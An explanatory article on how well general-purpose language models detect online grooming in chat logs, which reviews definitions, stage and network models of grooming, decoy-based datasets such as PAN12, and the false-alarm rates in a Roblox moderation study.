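# Detecting online grooming in chat messages with general-purpose language models: what zero-shot classifiers miss

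## What is online grooming, and what is a zero-shot classifier asked to do?

Online grooming, which some researchers call cybergrooming, is building a relationship with a child through digital messages in order to abuse the child sexually. The abuse may take place in person, or wholly online through sexual conversation and images. Most programs that look for grooming in chats are models that researchers trained specifically for that task, using chats that people had already labelled. Another approach is to give a chat log and a written description of grooming to a large language model, the general-purpose kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ask it whether a child is at risk. A language model that labels text from written instructions, without labelled examples, is called a zero-shot classifier.

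### What counts as grooming

Craven, Brown and Gilchrist (2006), in *Sexual grooming of children*, found that professionals had yet to agree on a definition, and compared three. Rachel O'Connell's 2003 definition described conduct by "a suspected paedophile" that would make a reasonable person fear that any meeting with the child had an unlawful purpose. Craven and colleagues objected that many people who groom children do not fit the clinical diagnosis of paedophilia, and that lay readers would find the rest of the wording ambiguous. They preferred Gillespie's definition, in which a would-be abuser befriends a child to win the child's trust, so that the child will go along with abuse. Their own definition also includes preparing the adults around the child, and names access, compliance and secrecy as the offender's goals.

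More recent definitions have converged somewhat. *From Vulnerable to Resilient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a literature review that found four recurring elements: the offender targets a minor, makes contact through online technology, has a sexual aim, and builds a false relationship to gain trust. The relationship separates grooming from a one-off sexual approach, which *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents* classes separately as sexual solicitation. The boundary is not clear-cut, though, as the *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (2025), from ECPAT, an international network of child-protection organisations, list grooming as a related term under "solicitation of children for sexual purposes".

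All these definitions turn on purpose, and purpose is not written in a chat log. Craven and colleagues observe that grooming looks much like innocent behaviour meant to broaden a young person's experience, and that the motive may be the only difference. Whoever writes instructions for a classifier therefore has to translate the purpose into behaviour that shows in messages. The main candidates are these:

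- Trust-building is praise, small talk, shared interests and attention that make a child feel close to the offender.
- Requests for personal details cover age, location, phone number, photographs and family circumstances.
- Isolation separates a child, physically or emotionally, from people who could intervene. An offender may ask whether the child is alone, or take the child's side against strict parents. Requests for secrecy are one form of isolation. Offenders often present the relationship as something unique that needs protecting from others, according to *Why They Speak Up (or Don't)*, and some use threats.
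- Compliance testing gauges what the child will agree to. Lorenzo-Dus, Izura and Pérez-Tattam (2016), in *Understanding Grooming Discourse in Computer-Mediated Environments*, found offenders daring the child, voicing the caution one would expect from the child, or seeming to hand over the decision ("just an idea, up to you").
- Sexual talk runs from romantic hints to explicit language. It accustoms the child to the subject, and it often gratifies the offender there and then.
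- Platform migration moves the conversation to another app, usually a more private one.
- Requests to meet in person come from some offenders and not others.

Few grooming tactics require suspicious words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) makes this point about keyword lists, which have nothing to match in praise, small talk or a question about a child's day. A language model can in principle do better because it processes whole sentences and their context.

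### Stages or overlapping strategies

O'Connell's definition came with a model of how grooming unfolds. She had spent about 50 hours in chat rooms for children and teenagers, posing as a child of 8, 10 or 12. *Talking the language of on-line abuse* (2003), a University of Central Lancashire news release, presented her paper as the result of more than five years of research. In her account, the offender first gets to know the child (friendship forming), then talks about family, school and personal life (relationship forming). He then works out how likely a parent or sibling is to notice (risk assessment) and establishes a special bond that must stay secret (exclusivity). He brings in sexual topics only after that. Some later summaries end with this fifth stage, while others add a concluding one, which Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues describe as calming the child's fears and avoiding exposure, and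 Zhang and colleagues as arranging a meeting.

NSPCC's *Tools to combat online harms* (2025), which the British children's charity produced with the consultancy PUBLIC, still divides grooming into stages, four in all, from targeting and approach to maintaining control. But the evidence for a fixed order is poor. In *A linguistic analysis of grooming strategies of online child sex offenders*, Black, Wollis and colleagues (2015) took 44 chats between convicted offenders and decoys (adults posing as children online to expose offenders), cut each chat into five equal parts, and counted the kinds of word that O'Connell's stages would predict in each. Friendship words were no more common in the first fifth than elsewhere, and relationship words were no more common in the second. Risk-assessment words, which the model predicts in the third fifth, were more frequent in the first two. Exclusivity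 words did appear later, more often in the third and fourth fifths than in the first. The test is crude, because the model doesn't imply stages of equal length, but if offenders followed a strict sequence, the word counts should have matched it more closely.

Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues coded the offenders' side of 24 decoy chats, about 75,000 words, and let a single stretch of text count under several strategies. Trust-building was the most frequent process, with an average of 272 instances per offender compared with 160 for sexual talk, and it occurred alongside the others. Offenders who did more of it also did more isolating (a correlation of 0.56), more asking to meet (0.53) and more sexual talk (0.48). Longer chats contain more of everything, which may explain part of this, but sexual talk, isolation and requests to meet did not correlate with one another, so length is unlikely to be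 the whole explanation. The researchers concluded that grooming is a network of strategies that occur together and vary in weight, and that earlier linear accounts were too rigid.

Powell, Casey and Rouse (2021), in *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats*, found a similar pattern in chats with real children. They studied the logs of 38 convicted men, each with one child victim, whose chats lasted from one day to 174 days. Talk of sexual activity made up 35 per cent of the offenders' moves and talk defining the relationship only 10 per cent, and the men shifted constantly between the two. Twenty of the men fell into a group that brought up sex or asked for images early, sometimes at first contact. Only 16 showed any wish to meet face to face. Powell and colleagues suggest that grooming may not feature at all in some online sexual offending against children, which again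 blurs the line between grooming and solicitation.

The disagreement matters in practice because a classifier rarely sees a relationship from beginning to end. If grooming came in stages, an excerpt would show how far it had progressed, and the pattern to look for would be a friendly opening followed by a sexual turn. If the strategies overlap, an excerpt from the sixth week may contain only small talk, and one from the first minute may already be sexual. Instructions that describe an orderly progression could then lead a model to miss both cases. The network account raises its own problem, because Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues found that talk about hobbies and daily activities accompanied nearly every other strategy, and they doubted that it helps tell them apart. Such talk is also common in innocent friendships. The combination should raise suspicion, for instance praise together with a question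 about who is at home and a suggestion to switch apps, but a classifier can detect a combination only if the text it receives contains all the parts.

### From chat log to yes or no

For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and two colleagues (2026) recorded about two million public chat messages from four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, and used language models to find the unsafe ones.

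Kaushik and Hasan first prepared the chat log by cutting it into blocks of 50 lines, because the same message can be harmless or part of grooming depending on the surrounding messages, and because models tend to make poor use of the middle of a long text. They kept a pseudonym and the words for each line, but no ages or account histories.

Their instructions to the model, or prompt, give it the role of a safety classifier for under-18s and set out four labels: Absolutely UNSAFE, Possibly UNSAFE, Possibly SAFE and Absolutely SAFE. Each label has a list of what belongs under it. Grooming is one of several entries under the most severe label, with trust-building, isolation and secrecy in brackets as its signs. Threats, profanity and attempts to move to another platform are also on that list, so the model is asked to detect more than grooming. The lists also overlap. Asking for age, gender, photos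 or contact information "with suspicious intent" appears under both unsafe labels, and the model has to decide which applies.

The model then generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the prompt, the log and the text generated so far. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during this process. Kaushik and Hasan required the answer to be exactly two lines, a decision and a short reason.

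Last, a rule turns the model's answer into a yes or a no. In their evaluation, Kaushik and Hasan counted only Absolutely SAFE as safe. Everything else became "unsafe", including Possibly SAFE, the label their prompt assigns to innocent compliments, casual joking and single personal questions. They chose this rule to reduce misses. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to reply 1 if it is sufficiently sure that a message is harassment, and 0 if it is not sure. A message the model was unsure about would therefore be flagged under the first rule but not the second.

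Researchers can also use the model's probabilities instead of a written answer. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label online comments, gives the model four options from "Definitely not OK" to "Definitely OK" and reads its probabilities at the point where the answer would begin. It then flags a set number of the highest-scoring comments, which makes the cut-off an explicit choice.

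### Relatives of the zero-shot classifier

Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled examples to the instructions without changing the model. As examples, Kaushik and Hasan used short extracts from conversations that the models had mislabelled with zero-shot prompts, along with some that the models had labelled correctly.

A fine-tuned classifier is a model whose weights have been adjusted on labelled examples of the task. It needs a collection of grooming chats to learn from, and it picks up whatever is peculiar about them. According to *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025), work on such classifiers usually labels an entire chat as grooming or not grooming and relies mainly on decoy conversations.

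A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a broad safety policy. Sabadin and colleagues mention one, Qwen3Guard, whose developers report support for 119 languages. A guard model's definition of "unsafe" is set during training, whereas the user of a zero-shot classifier writes the definition and can quickly change it. Much of the appeal of zero-shot classifiers is this flexibility, along with not having to collect children's conversations for training.

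Different users want different things from such a classifier. Platforms have far more chat than human moderators can read. Roblox's automated system handles billions of messages a day, and Sabadin and colleagues note that companies increasingly deploy language models as moderators. Researchers use classifiers to narrow down large collections of chat. Kaushik and Hasan ran their chosen model, with few-shot prompting, over the whole Roblox corpus and drew their manual review from the 5,208 blocks it labelled Absolutely UNSAFE. A child or a worried parent may also paste a conversation into a chatbot. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, simulated this situation with six models, now several generations old, wording the questions as a child or a bystander might. They asked every question ten times to check for consistency and graded the free-text replies from +2, for identifying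 grooming and giving evidence, to −2, for denying it with harmful reasoning. A reply that argued both sides without concluding scored zero.

### Measuring the errors

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful conversation that it labels safe; a false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless conversation that it labels harmful. Four measures follow:

- Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags.
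- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are harmful.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays low if either is low.

Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is misleading when harm is rare. In the random sample that Kaushik and Hasan labelled by hand, 287 of 1,967 English-language conversations were unsafe. A program that labelled them all safe would have been 85 per cent accurate but missed all 287 unsafe ones.

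Rarity also governs precision. Write r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of all conversations that are harmful. The classifier then correctly flags a fraction r × p of everything it sees and wrongly flags a fraction f × (1 − p), which gives

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 conversations on a hypothetical platform are grooming. A classifier with 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless conversations. Of its 575 flags, 80 would be right, a precision of about 14 per cent and an F1 of about 24 per cent. For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.8 per cent.

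The same classifier would have a different precision when used by parents, because they paste in chats that already worry them. If one in five of those chats were grooming and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5 per cent, the formula would give a precision of 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher, though, because the harmless chats that worry a parent are the ones that most resemble grooming.

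## What chat logs are the classifiers tested on, and do they resemble real grooming?

To measure a classifier's recall or false-alarm rate, researchers need chats already known to be grooming or not. Chats between offenders and real children are hard to obtain because they involve victims, police hold most of them, and some countries forbid anyone outside a criminal investigation to have them. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) knew of only one earlier detection study that had used real grooming chats. Those chats came from the children's game MovieStarPlanet and are not public. Large logs of general platform chat exist, such as the 39 million messages from LiveMe broadcasts listed in *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of the field, or the Roblox chat that Kaushik and Hasan recorded. But most published scores come from chats in which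 an adult posed as the child.

### Perverted Justice and PAN12

Nearly all the public grooming chats come from Perverted Justice, a group whose trained volunteers acted as decoys in chat rooms and helped the police to convict the adults who approached them. After a conviction, the group published the chat on its website. It ended its decoy operations in 2019, after more than 600 convictions. Researchers have repackaged the chats several times:

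| Collection | Size | Grooming share | Harmless chat | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perverted Justice | Chats from over 600 convictions | All | None | Court convictions |
| ChatCoder2 (2011) | 497 complete chats | All | None | Convictions; researchers also labelled the messages in 155 chats by phase |
| PAN12 (2012) | 222,055 short conversations | 2.6% | Omegle and IRC | Origin of the chat; one expert for individual lines |
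| PANC (2021) | 32,510 segments | 9.8% | Taken from PAN12 | Carried over from ChatCoder2 and PAN12 |

Giacomo Inches and Fabio Crestani built PAN12 for a 2012 competition at PAN, a series of text-analysis challenges. In *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Short User-Generated Documents*, Inches (2015) explains that he wanted some of the harmless conversations to be sexual, so that a program could not succeed by looking for sexual words. He therefore used chats from Omegle, a website that paired anonymous strangers, some of whom engaged in cybersex. Omegle supplies 65 per cent of the conversations. He also looked for everyday private chat, but found that few people publish it, and settled for public logs of Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an older group-chat system. The IRC channels, which supply another 32 per cent, dealt with subjects such as HTML, Linux and MySQL.

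Inches split each log wherever the conversation paused for more than 25 minutes, and left out pieces longer than 150 messages. A chat that had lasted for weeks became many short conversations in no particular order. He also made grooming more common in the data than he believed it was in reality. Earlier researchers had found that 0.25 per cent of searches on file-sharing networks were paedophile queries, and he set the share of grooming about ten times higher than that to keep the task feasible.

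Each conversation is labeled by its source. It counts as grooming if a convicted offender writes in it, even if he only says hello, and as harmless if it comes from Omegle or IRC. Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, point out that some of the Omegle chats may contain grooming. The test would count a correct flag on one of those chats as a false positive, lowering the classifier's score.

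A classifier trained on data built this way can score well by telling the sources apart, without detecting anything an offender does to a child. Inches lists the most frequent words in each source. They include "bugzilla", "html5" and "w3" for one of the two IRC collections, "msn" and "asl" (a request for age, sex and location) for Omegle, and "hey", "yeah", "cool" and "ya" for Perverted Justice. These differences in topic and register are enough to separate most of the conversations.

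The competition results hint at the same problem. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* ranks 16 teams on finding the offenders among all the users. The winners scored 0.93 on F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. On a second task, picking out the lines most typical of the offenders' behaviour, the same team scored 0.0002. The best score by any team was 0.48, on a measure that favours recall. The comparison is rough, since some teams may have put little work into the second task. A single expert also produced the answer key, and *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, a paper from one of the competing teams, notes that there were no guidelines on which posts counted as grooming. Still, a program could evidently find offenders very well without being able to identify the lines that showed grooming.

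### Collections for early detection

PAN12 is also poorly suited to stopping grooming while it is happening, because its short, unordered pieces don't show how far a relationship had progressed. VTPAN, a dataset derived from PAN12, keeps only about a tenth of the collection. It excludes conversations with a single participant or with fewer than six messages from each user. This removed many fragments that came from an offender's chat but contained nothing predatory, but the remaining pieces are still out of order.

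Vogt and colleagues therefore built PANC, which combines the 497 complete grooming chats of ChatCoder2 with harmless segments from PAN12. They fine-tuned several versions of BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model, to classify a window of 50 messages at a time. The detector moves this window along the chat and raises an alarm when it labels more than five of the last ten windows as grooming. The standard-sized version, BERT-base, reached a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.82.

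An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, retrained these detectors and tested them on 69 complete grooming chats and 11,733 harmless segments. BERT-base caught all 69 chats, but its precision was only 0.22. The precision figures from both studies imply that it wrongly flagged between 2 and 3 per cent of the harmless segments, so the detector itself had hardly changed. Precision was lower because the new test had only 69 grooming items, each a whole chat, while Vogt and colleagues had used 1,426 segments cut from the complete chats. With so few grooming items to find, false alarms at a similar rate made up most of the flags.

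Even the false-alarm rate is probably too favourable. The grooming chats in this test average 2,050 messages, while the harmless segments average 36. The detector therefore gets about 2,000 chances to flag a long grooming chat, one per window, while a typical harmless segment is shorter than a single window. This makes perfect recall less impressive, and the test doesn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a harmless friendship of 2,000 messages. Vogt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no complete harmless chats to test.

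An and colleagues also checked which message set off each alarm in the grooming chats. For BERT-base, nearly half of the alarms came at messages that fitted none of the grooming categories, and another 29 per cent came at exchanges of personal information. Scoring by whole chat counts all of these as successes. They propose crediting an alarm only if it comes at a message that introduces sexual topics or works towards a meeting. This is stricter, but it treats the exchange of personal information as harmless, although offenders use that phase to build trust. A detector could therefore score well while ignoring trust-building.

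### Decoys, police officers and real victims

Unlike children, decoys are trying to get the offender to incriminate himself. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, examined how this changes the chats. They compared three sets of 20 chats from the United States, one from Perverted Justice, one between offenders and police officers posing as children, and one between offenders and real victims. Two annotators worked out the coding scheme together, and one of them then coded most of the chats.

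When an offender was vague about what he wanted, decoys and officers kept asking what he meant and pretended not to understand innuendo. Some mentioned their pyjamas when he asked for a picture, which prompted him to ask for something more explicit. The researchers did not see victims probing this way. In the victims' chats, the offender did most of the prompting on sexual topics. Victims also ended uncomfortable conversations sooner and more firmly, with a "no" where a decoy might write "idk". To get out of video calls and meetings, decoys and officers invented obstacles such as a broken camera or an angry parent, which victims rarely did.

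The age difference came up in 95 per cent of the decoy chats and 90 per cent of the police chats, but in only 35 per cent of the victims' chats. Sexual history came up in 95, 75 and 50 per cent respectively. Ringenberg and colleagues suggest that many victims already knew the offender, so neither side needed to ask. Chat length explains some of the differences, because a longer chat has more chances to contain a given tactic, and the decoy chats averaged 1,425 lines while the victims' chats averaged 523. Length can't explain the age figures, though, since the police chats were the shortest, at 257 lines. A classifier that relies on a stated age gap would therefore do much better on decoy and police chats than on chats with real victims.

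There is stronger evidence that stings make offenders more explicit than that they make them turn sexual sooner. Ringenberg and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that offenders do turn sexual sooner in stings, because decoys and officers want a quick arrest and respond more openly to sexual talk. But the decoy chats in this sample were the longest, and the comparison did not measure when sexual talk began. Early sexual approaches were also common in the chats with real children that Powell and colleagues studied.

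Studies also disagree about force. Vogt and colleagues cite two linguistic studies which found that Perverted Justice chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion that occur in real cases. Ringenberg and colleagues found no significant difference in coercion between their three groups, but with 20 chats in each group, they could have detected only a large difference.

### Human risk ratings against model scores

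Two papers from February 2025 examined how closely language models' ratings of grooming passages match people's, and whether the match varies with who the offender was talking to. Both papers used fine-tuned classifiers, so their results don't directly measure how a zero-shot classifier would perform.

Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, started from human annotations of twelve grooming strategies, including compliments, secrecy, coercion, requests for images and negative comments about the child's family. For every run of three messages, each strategy gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partly present and 1 if it is fully present. The risk score is the sum:

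n = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₂

A passage with a clear compliment and a hint of secrecy therefore scores 1.5. The score counts strategies without weighting them by seriousness, so a compliment adds as much as coercion.

The researchers then sorted the scores into moderate, significant and severe risk, using a "fuzzy" method in which a passage can belong partly to several categories. Membership follows a bell curve, φ(n − m), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) and the centre m is 0.2 for moderate, 1 for significant and 2 for severe. A passage goes into the highest category in which its membership exceeds 0.5, so "severe" means that annotators saw about two or more strategies within three messages. The exact boundaries are unclear because the printed curves for significant and severe risk never rise above 0.40, so the researchers must have rescaled them.

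Bihani and colleagues fine-tuned SBERT, a relative of BERT that turns sentences into lists of numbers, to predict the score. They did this separately for police, victim and decoy chats, and measured the mean squared difference between the predicted and the human scores:

| Human risk rating | Police | Victims | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.88 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Significant | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.75 |
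| Severe | 6.59 | 9.10 | 7.76 |
| All passages | 3.55 | 3.43 | 3.22 |

The squared error of 9.10 on severe passages in victims' chats means that predictions were typically off by about three strategies. Part of the increase is to be expected, because a model that predicts middling scores will be furthest off at the top of the scale. Squared errors also don't show whether a prediction was too high or too low. In a follow-up, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz report that high-risk passages had received scores that were much too low, which they attribute to implicit and coded language. In the first paper, Bihani and colleagues read the passages with the worst errors and found that many contained nothing sexually explicit. The offender was manipulating the child indirectly, in words that looked innocuous. They don't say how many such cases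 they found, so the explanation rests on their reading of the errors.

For the follow-up, Bihani and Rayz had three fine-tuned models assign the risk category directly, from four messages at a time. All three did well on moderate risk, with F1 between 0.83 and 0.90, and poorly on significant risk, with F1 between 0.26 and 0.49. Scores for severe risk ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. The researchers attributed many of the errors to words missing from the models' vocabulary, such as misspellings and abbreviations, which made up 31 per cent of the words in decoy chats, 27 per cent in police chats and 21 per cent in victims' chats. Decoy chats also had the lowest overall F1, at about 0.60. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the models scored slightly higher on police chats (about 0.71) than on victims' chats (about 0.68), even though the police chats had more unknown words.

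Neither paper shows that models do worse on victims' chats in general. Victims' chats had the largest error only for severe passages, and in the follow-up, decoy chats had the largest error overall. The researchers also didn't train a model on decoy chats and test it on victims' chats, as a platform relying on PAN12 would in effect do. Every passage came from a grooming chat, so the results don't measure false alarms. The low scores for indirect manipulation are the finding most likely to matter for zero-shot classifiers, but those are far larger models that can take in much more than four messages, and they may handle slang and innuendo better.

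### Near-perfect scores on PAN12

Fine-tuned versions of Llama, a family of language models from Meta, have left little room for improvement on PAN12. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins reported an F1 of 0.98 in *Fine-Tuning Llama 2 Large Language Models for Detecting Online Sexual Predatory Chats* (2024), using a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable weights). They limited its input to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Grooming segments in PANC average 291 words, so the model probably processed only a fraction of many conversations. Some grooming is obvious within 100 words, but we would also expect such a high score from so little text if the sources of the chats are easy to tell apart.

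A year later, Hamm and McKeever fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B to test whether the offender's tone affects detection. They first had another model label the tone of each conversation, and it labelled 47 per cent of the grooming conversations and 26 per cent of the harmless ones positive rather than negative. The comparison is uneven because they used only the offender's messages from the grooming chats but everyone's messages from the harmless chats, and many of the harmless chats were about software problems.

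Llama reached an F1 of 0.99 on all the conversations together, and 1.00 when Hamm and McKeever trained and tested it on either tone alone. They conclude that grooming in a positive tone is easier to detect, but their evidence comes mainly from a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, which scored 0.92 on positive chats and 0.90 on negative ones. It scored 0.93 when they trained it on positive chats and tested it on negative ones, a score that should have been lower if tone made much difference.

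The support vector machine scored 0.94 on the full collection using only weighted word frequencies, with no information about word order or who was replying to whom. Since word frequencies are enough to score this high, the test does not show whether a better model recognises manipulation.

The models may also have been trained on the test chats already. The Perverted Justice chats were on the open web for years, on a site that presented them as the words of convicted offenders, and PAN (2012) offers PAN12 as a free download. PAN asked the original competitors not to use search engines because the data were public. Given this availability, and because developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, many current models have probably processed some of these chats. However, neither Llama study tested for this, and developers may have filtered the chats out. Hamm and McKeever found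 that Llama's error was already low after one pass through the training data, and took this as a sign of its general grasp of language. Earlier exposure to the chats would produce the same pattern, and so would an easy task. Such exposure could be a bigger problem for zero-shot classifiers, whose scores are meant to measure what a model can do without labelled examples. A direct check would compare a model's results on the public sting chats with its results on similar unpublished ones.

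Even if none of these doubts applied, a score of 0.99 would not carry over to live chat. Hamm and McKeever used a set of conversations in which about 3.6 per cent were grooming. At that share, precision and recall of 0.99 imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.04 per cent. On a platform where one conversation in 10,000 is grooming, a classifier with the same error rates would have a precision of about 21 per cent.

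The false-alarm rate would almost certainly rise as well, because live chat includes many kinds of conversation that PAN12 lacks. Inches acknowledges that the collection has no ordinary one-to-one chats between people who use a private messaging service. Vogt and colleagues add that its only intimate harmless conversations are between strangers on Omegle, and that the chats are too old to contain emojis. PAN12 also has no contrast pairs, in which nearly the same words are harmful in one message and harmless in the other. A classifier can therefore score 0.99 on PAN12 without having to distinguish an offender's affection from a cousin's, a teammate's or a best friend's.

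## How accurate are zero-shot classifiers on real children's chat?

The closest published test is the Roblox study, in which Kaushik and Hasan ran four language models on chat from a platform used by many children. With zero-shot instructions, the model with the best F1 flagged 73 per cent of the unsafe conversations, but also about a third of the harmless ones. The researchers scored all kinds of unsafe chat together, so we don't know how much grooming the model caught.

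### Recording and labelling the chat

Roblox gives outside researchers no way to download chat, so Kaushik and Hasan joined public servers of four popular games and recorded video of the chat window for a week in each game's 9+ and 13+ settings. They turned the video into text with character-recognition software, which recovered 92 per cent of the messages in two hours of footage that they also transcribed by hand. The full collection has 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. They divided it into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines.

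These are real conversations, but nobody knows which speakers were children. The servers hold between 15 and 48 players, so a 50-line block can mix several conversations, and an approach to one child may take up only a few lines. Roblox's own filter had already replaced blocked words with # signs, so the models had to find what it had let through. That is probably harder than classifying raw chat, although a row of # signs is a hint that someone has just broken a rule. The recordings date from 2024 and 2025, and the mix of speakers may have changed since then, because Roblox now requires an age check before anyone can chat and restricts chat to similar age groups unless two users are confirmed as "Trusted Connections".

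The researchers drew 2,000 blocks at random for the test set. Two annotators labelled them safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. Excluding 33 blocks that were not in English left 1,680 safe and 287 unsafe blocks. The researchers don't report how often the annotators initially disagreed, so it is hard to say how many of the models' errors are borderline cases on which careful people might also disagree.

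The four models were gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI), Mistral 7B (Mistral), Llama 4 (Meta) and Phi-4 (Microsoft). Anyone can download their weights, so the researchers could run them on their own machines without sending children's messages to an outside company.

### Scores of the four models

Kaushik and Hasan report these results, in per cent:

| Model | Prompting | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
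| gpt-oss-120B | Zero-shot | 26.1 | 73.5 | 38.5 | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Few-shot | 31.9 | 71.4 | 44.1 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Zero-shot | 20.3 | 46.3 | 28.3 | 66.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Few-shot | 18.6 | 86.4 | 30.7 | 43.9 |
| Llama 4 | Zero-shot | 17.3 | 81.5 | 28.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama 4 | Few-shot | 22.6 | 59.6 | 32.8 | 64.9 |
| Phi-4 | Zero-shot | 32.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 | 79.4 |
| Phi-4 | Few-shot | 35.5 | 42.2 | 38.5 | 80.7 |

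Unsafe conversations make up 14.6 per cent of this test set, so a program that flagged every conversation would have a precision of 14.6 per cent and an F1 of 25.5. With zero-shot prompts, Mistral and Llama 4 beat that F1 by only about three points. A program that labelled everything safe would be 85 per cent accurate, and none of the eight accuracy figures reaches that level.

The better classifiers are still useful for narrowing down a large collection. With few-shot prompting, gpt-oss-120B flagged about a third of the conversations, and that third contained 71 per cent of the unsafe ones. A random third would contain only a third of them on average. The test included 287 unsafe conversations, so each recall figure has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points.

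None of these figures measures recall on grooming. "Unsafe" also covers profanity, bullying, threats, hate speech, self-harm, sexual talk and the sharing of contact details, and the researchers don't break down the 287 unsafe conversations by type. gpt-oss-120B missed about 76 of the 287 with zero-shot prompting. If 50 of the 287 were grooming, it could have caught all 50 or none of them with the same overall recall.

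In the rest of the collection, gpt-oss-120B labelled 5,208 blocks Absolutely UNSAFE. Its explanations mentioned grooming in 1,255 of them, profanity in 1,425 and bullying or harassment in 1,350, and a block could count under more than one heading. The explanations are partly wrong, but they suggest that grooming made up perhaps a quarter of what the model found. If the same share applies to the 287, about 72 were grooming, still few enough for the model to have missed every case. It surely did better than that, but its recall was probably lower on grooming than on insults and swearing, which single words can reveal. Kaushik and Hasan mention that models missed grooming when it took the form of building trust.

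### Counting the false alarms

Kaushik and Hasan don't report false-alarm rates, but precision and recall are enough to work them out. Zero-shot gpt-oss-120B had a recall of 73.46 per cent, which is about 211 of the 287 unsafe conversations. Its precision was 26.09 per cent, so those 211 were about a quarter of everything it flagged:

false alarms = 211 / 0.2609 − 211 ≈ 598

That is 598 of the 1,680 safe conversations, a false-alarm rate of about 36 per cent. The same calculation for every row gives:

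| Model | Prompting | Unsafe flagged (of 287) | Safe flagged (of 1,680) | False-alarm rate | Recall minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Zero-shot | 211 | 598 | 36% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Few-shot | 205 | 437 | 26% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | Zero-shot | 133 | 521 | 31% | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Few-shot | 248 | 1,083 | 64% | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 | Zero-shot | 234 | 1,122 | 67% | 0.15 |
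| Llama 4 | Few-shot | 171 | 586 | 35% | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | Zero-shot | 115 | 243 | 14% | 0.26 |
| Phi-4 | Few-shot | 121 | 220 | 13% | 0.29 |

The counts for zero-shot gpt-oss-120B imply an accuracy of 65.7 per cent, but the published figure is 69.5. Part of the explanation seems to be that the test set was slightly larger than the researchers describe. Six of the eight rows match their published accuracy exactly if there were 1,999 conversations, 287 unsafe and 1,712 safe. The label counts for the rest of the collection support this, since they add up to 36,857, exactly 1,999 short of the total. The researchers probably scored nearly all the non-English blocks as safe instead of leaving them out. This lowers the false-alarm rates by about one percentage point at most.

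The published figures for zero-shot gpt-oss-120B still don't fit. All four would be correct if the set had 1,999 conversations, only 260 of them unsafe, and the model flagged 191 of the unsafe ones and 541 of the 1,739 safe ones. The researchers may have scored this run against an earlier version of their labels. If so, the false-alarm rate would be 31 per cent instead of 36.

Either false-alarm rate would be unworkable where unsafe chat is rarer. If 1 per cent of conversations on a platform were unsafe, and the model made errors at the same rates as on Roblox, then out of 10,000 conversations it would catch 73 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 3,500 of the other 9,900. Only about 2 per cent of its flags would be right, and using the lower false-alarm rate barely changes this. The Roblox precision of 26 per cent looks tolerable only because about one conversation in seven was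 unsafe, and grooming alone must be rarer than that.

### What a few examples change

Adding examples to the prompt raised every model's F1 by 2 to 6 points, but it changed the models' errors in very different ways. Without examples, Mistral missed more than half of the unsafe conversations. With them, it flagged about two-thirds of all conversations, safe or not, and its F1 rose only from 28 to 31. Llama 4 flagged fewer conversations when given examples. Its recall fell from 82 to 60 per cent, and its false-alarm rate from 67 to 35 per cent.

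Suppose a classifier ranks conversations from most to least suspicious and flags everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe conversations but also flags more harmless ones. The ranking doesn't change, so the classifier is no better at telling the two apart. It improves only if it ranks unsafe conversations higher relative to harmless ones, which lets it catch more of them without raising more false alarms. The researchers asked for labels rather than a ranking, but examples in a prompt can similarly make a model flag conversations more readily or make it better at telling unsafe ones from harmless ones.

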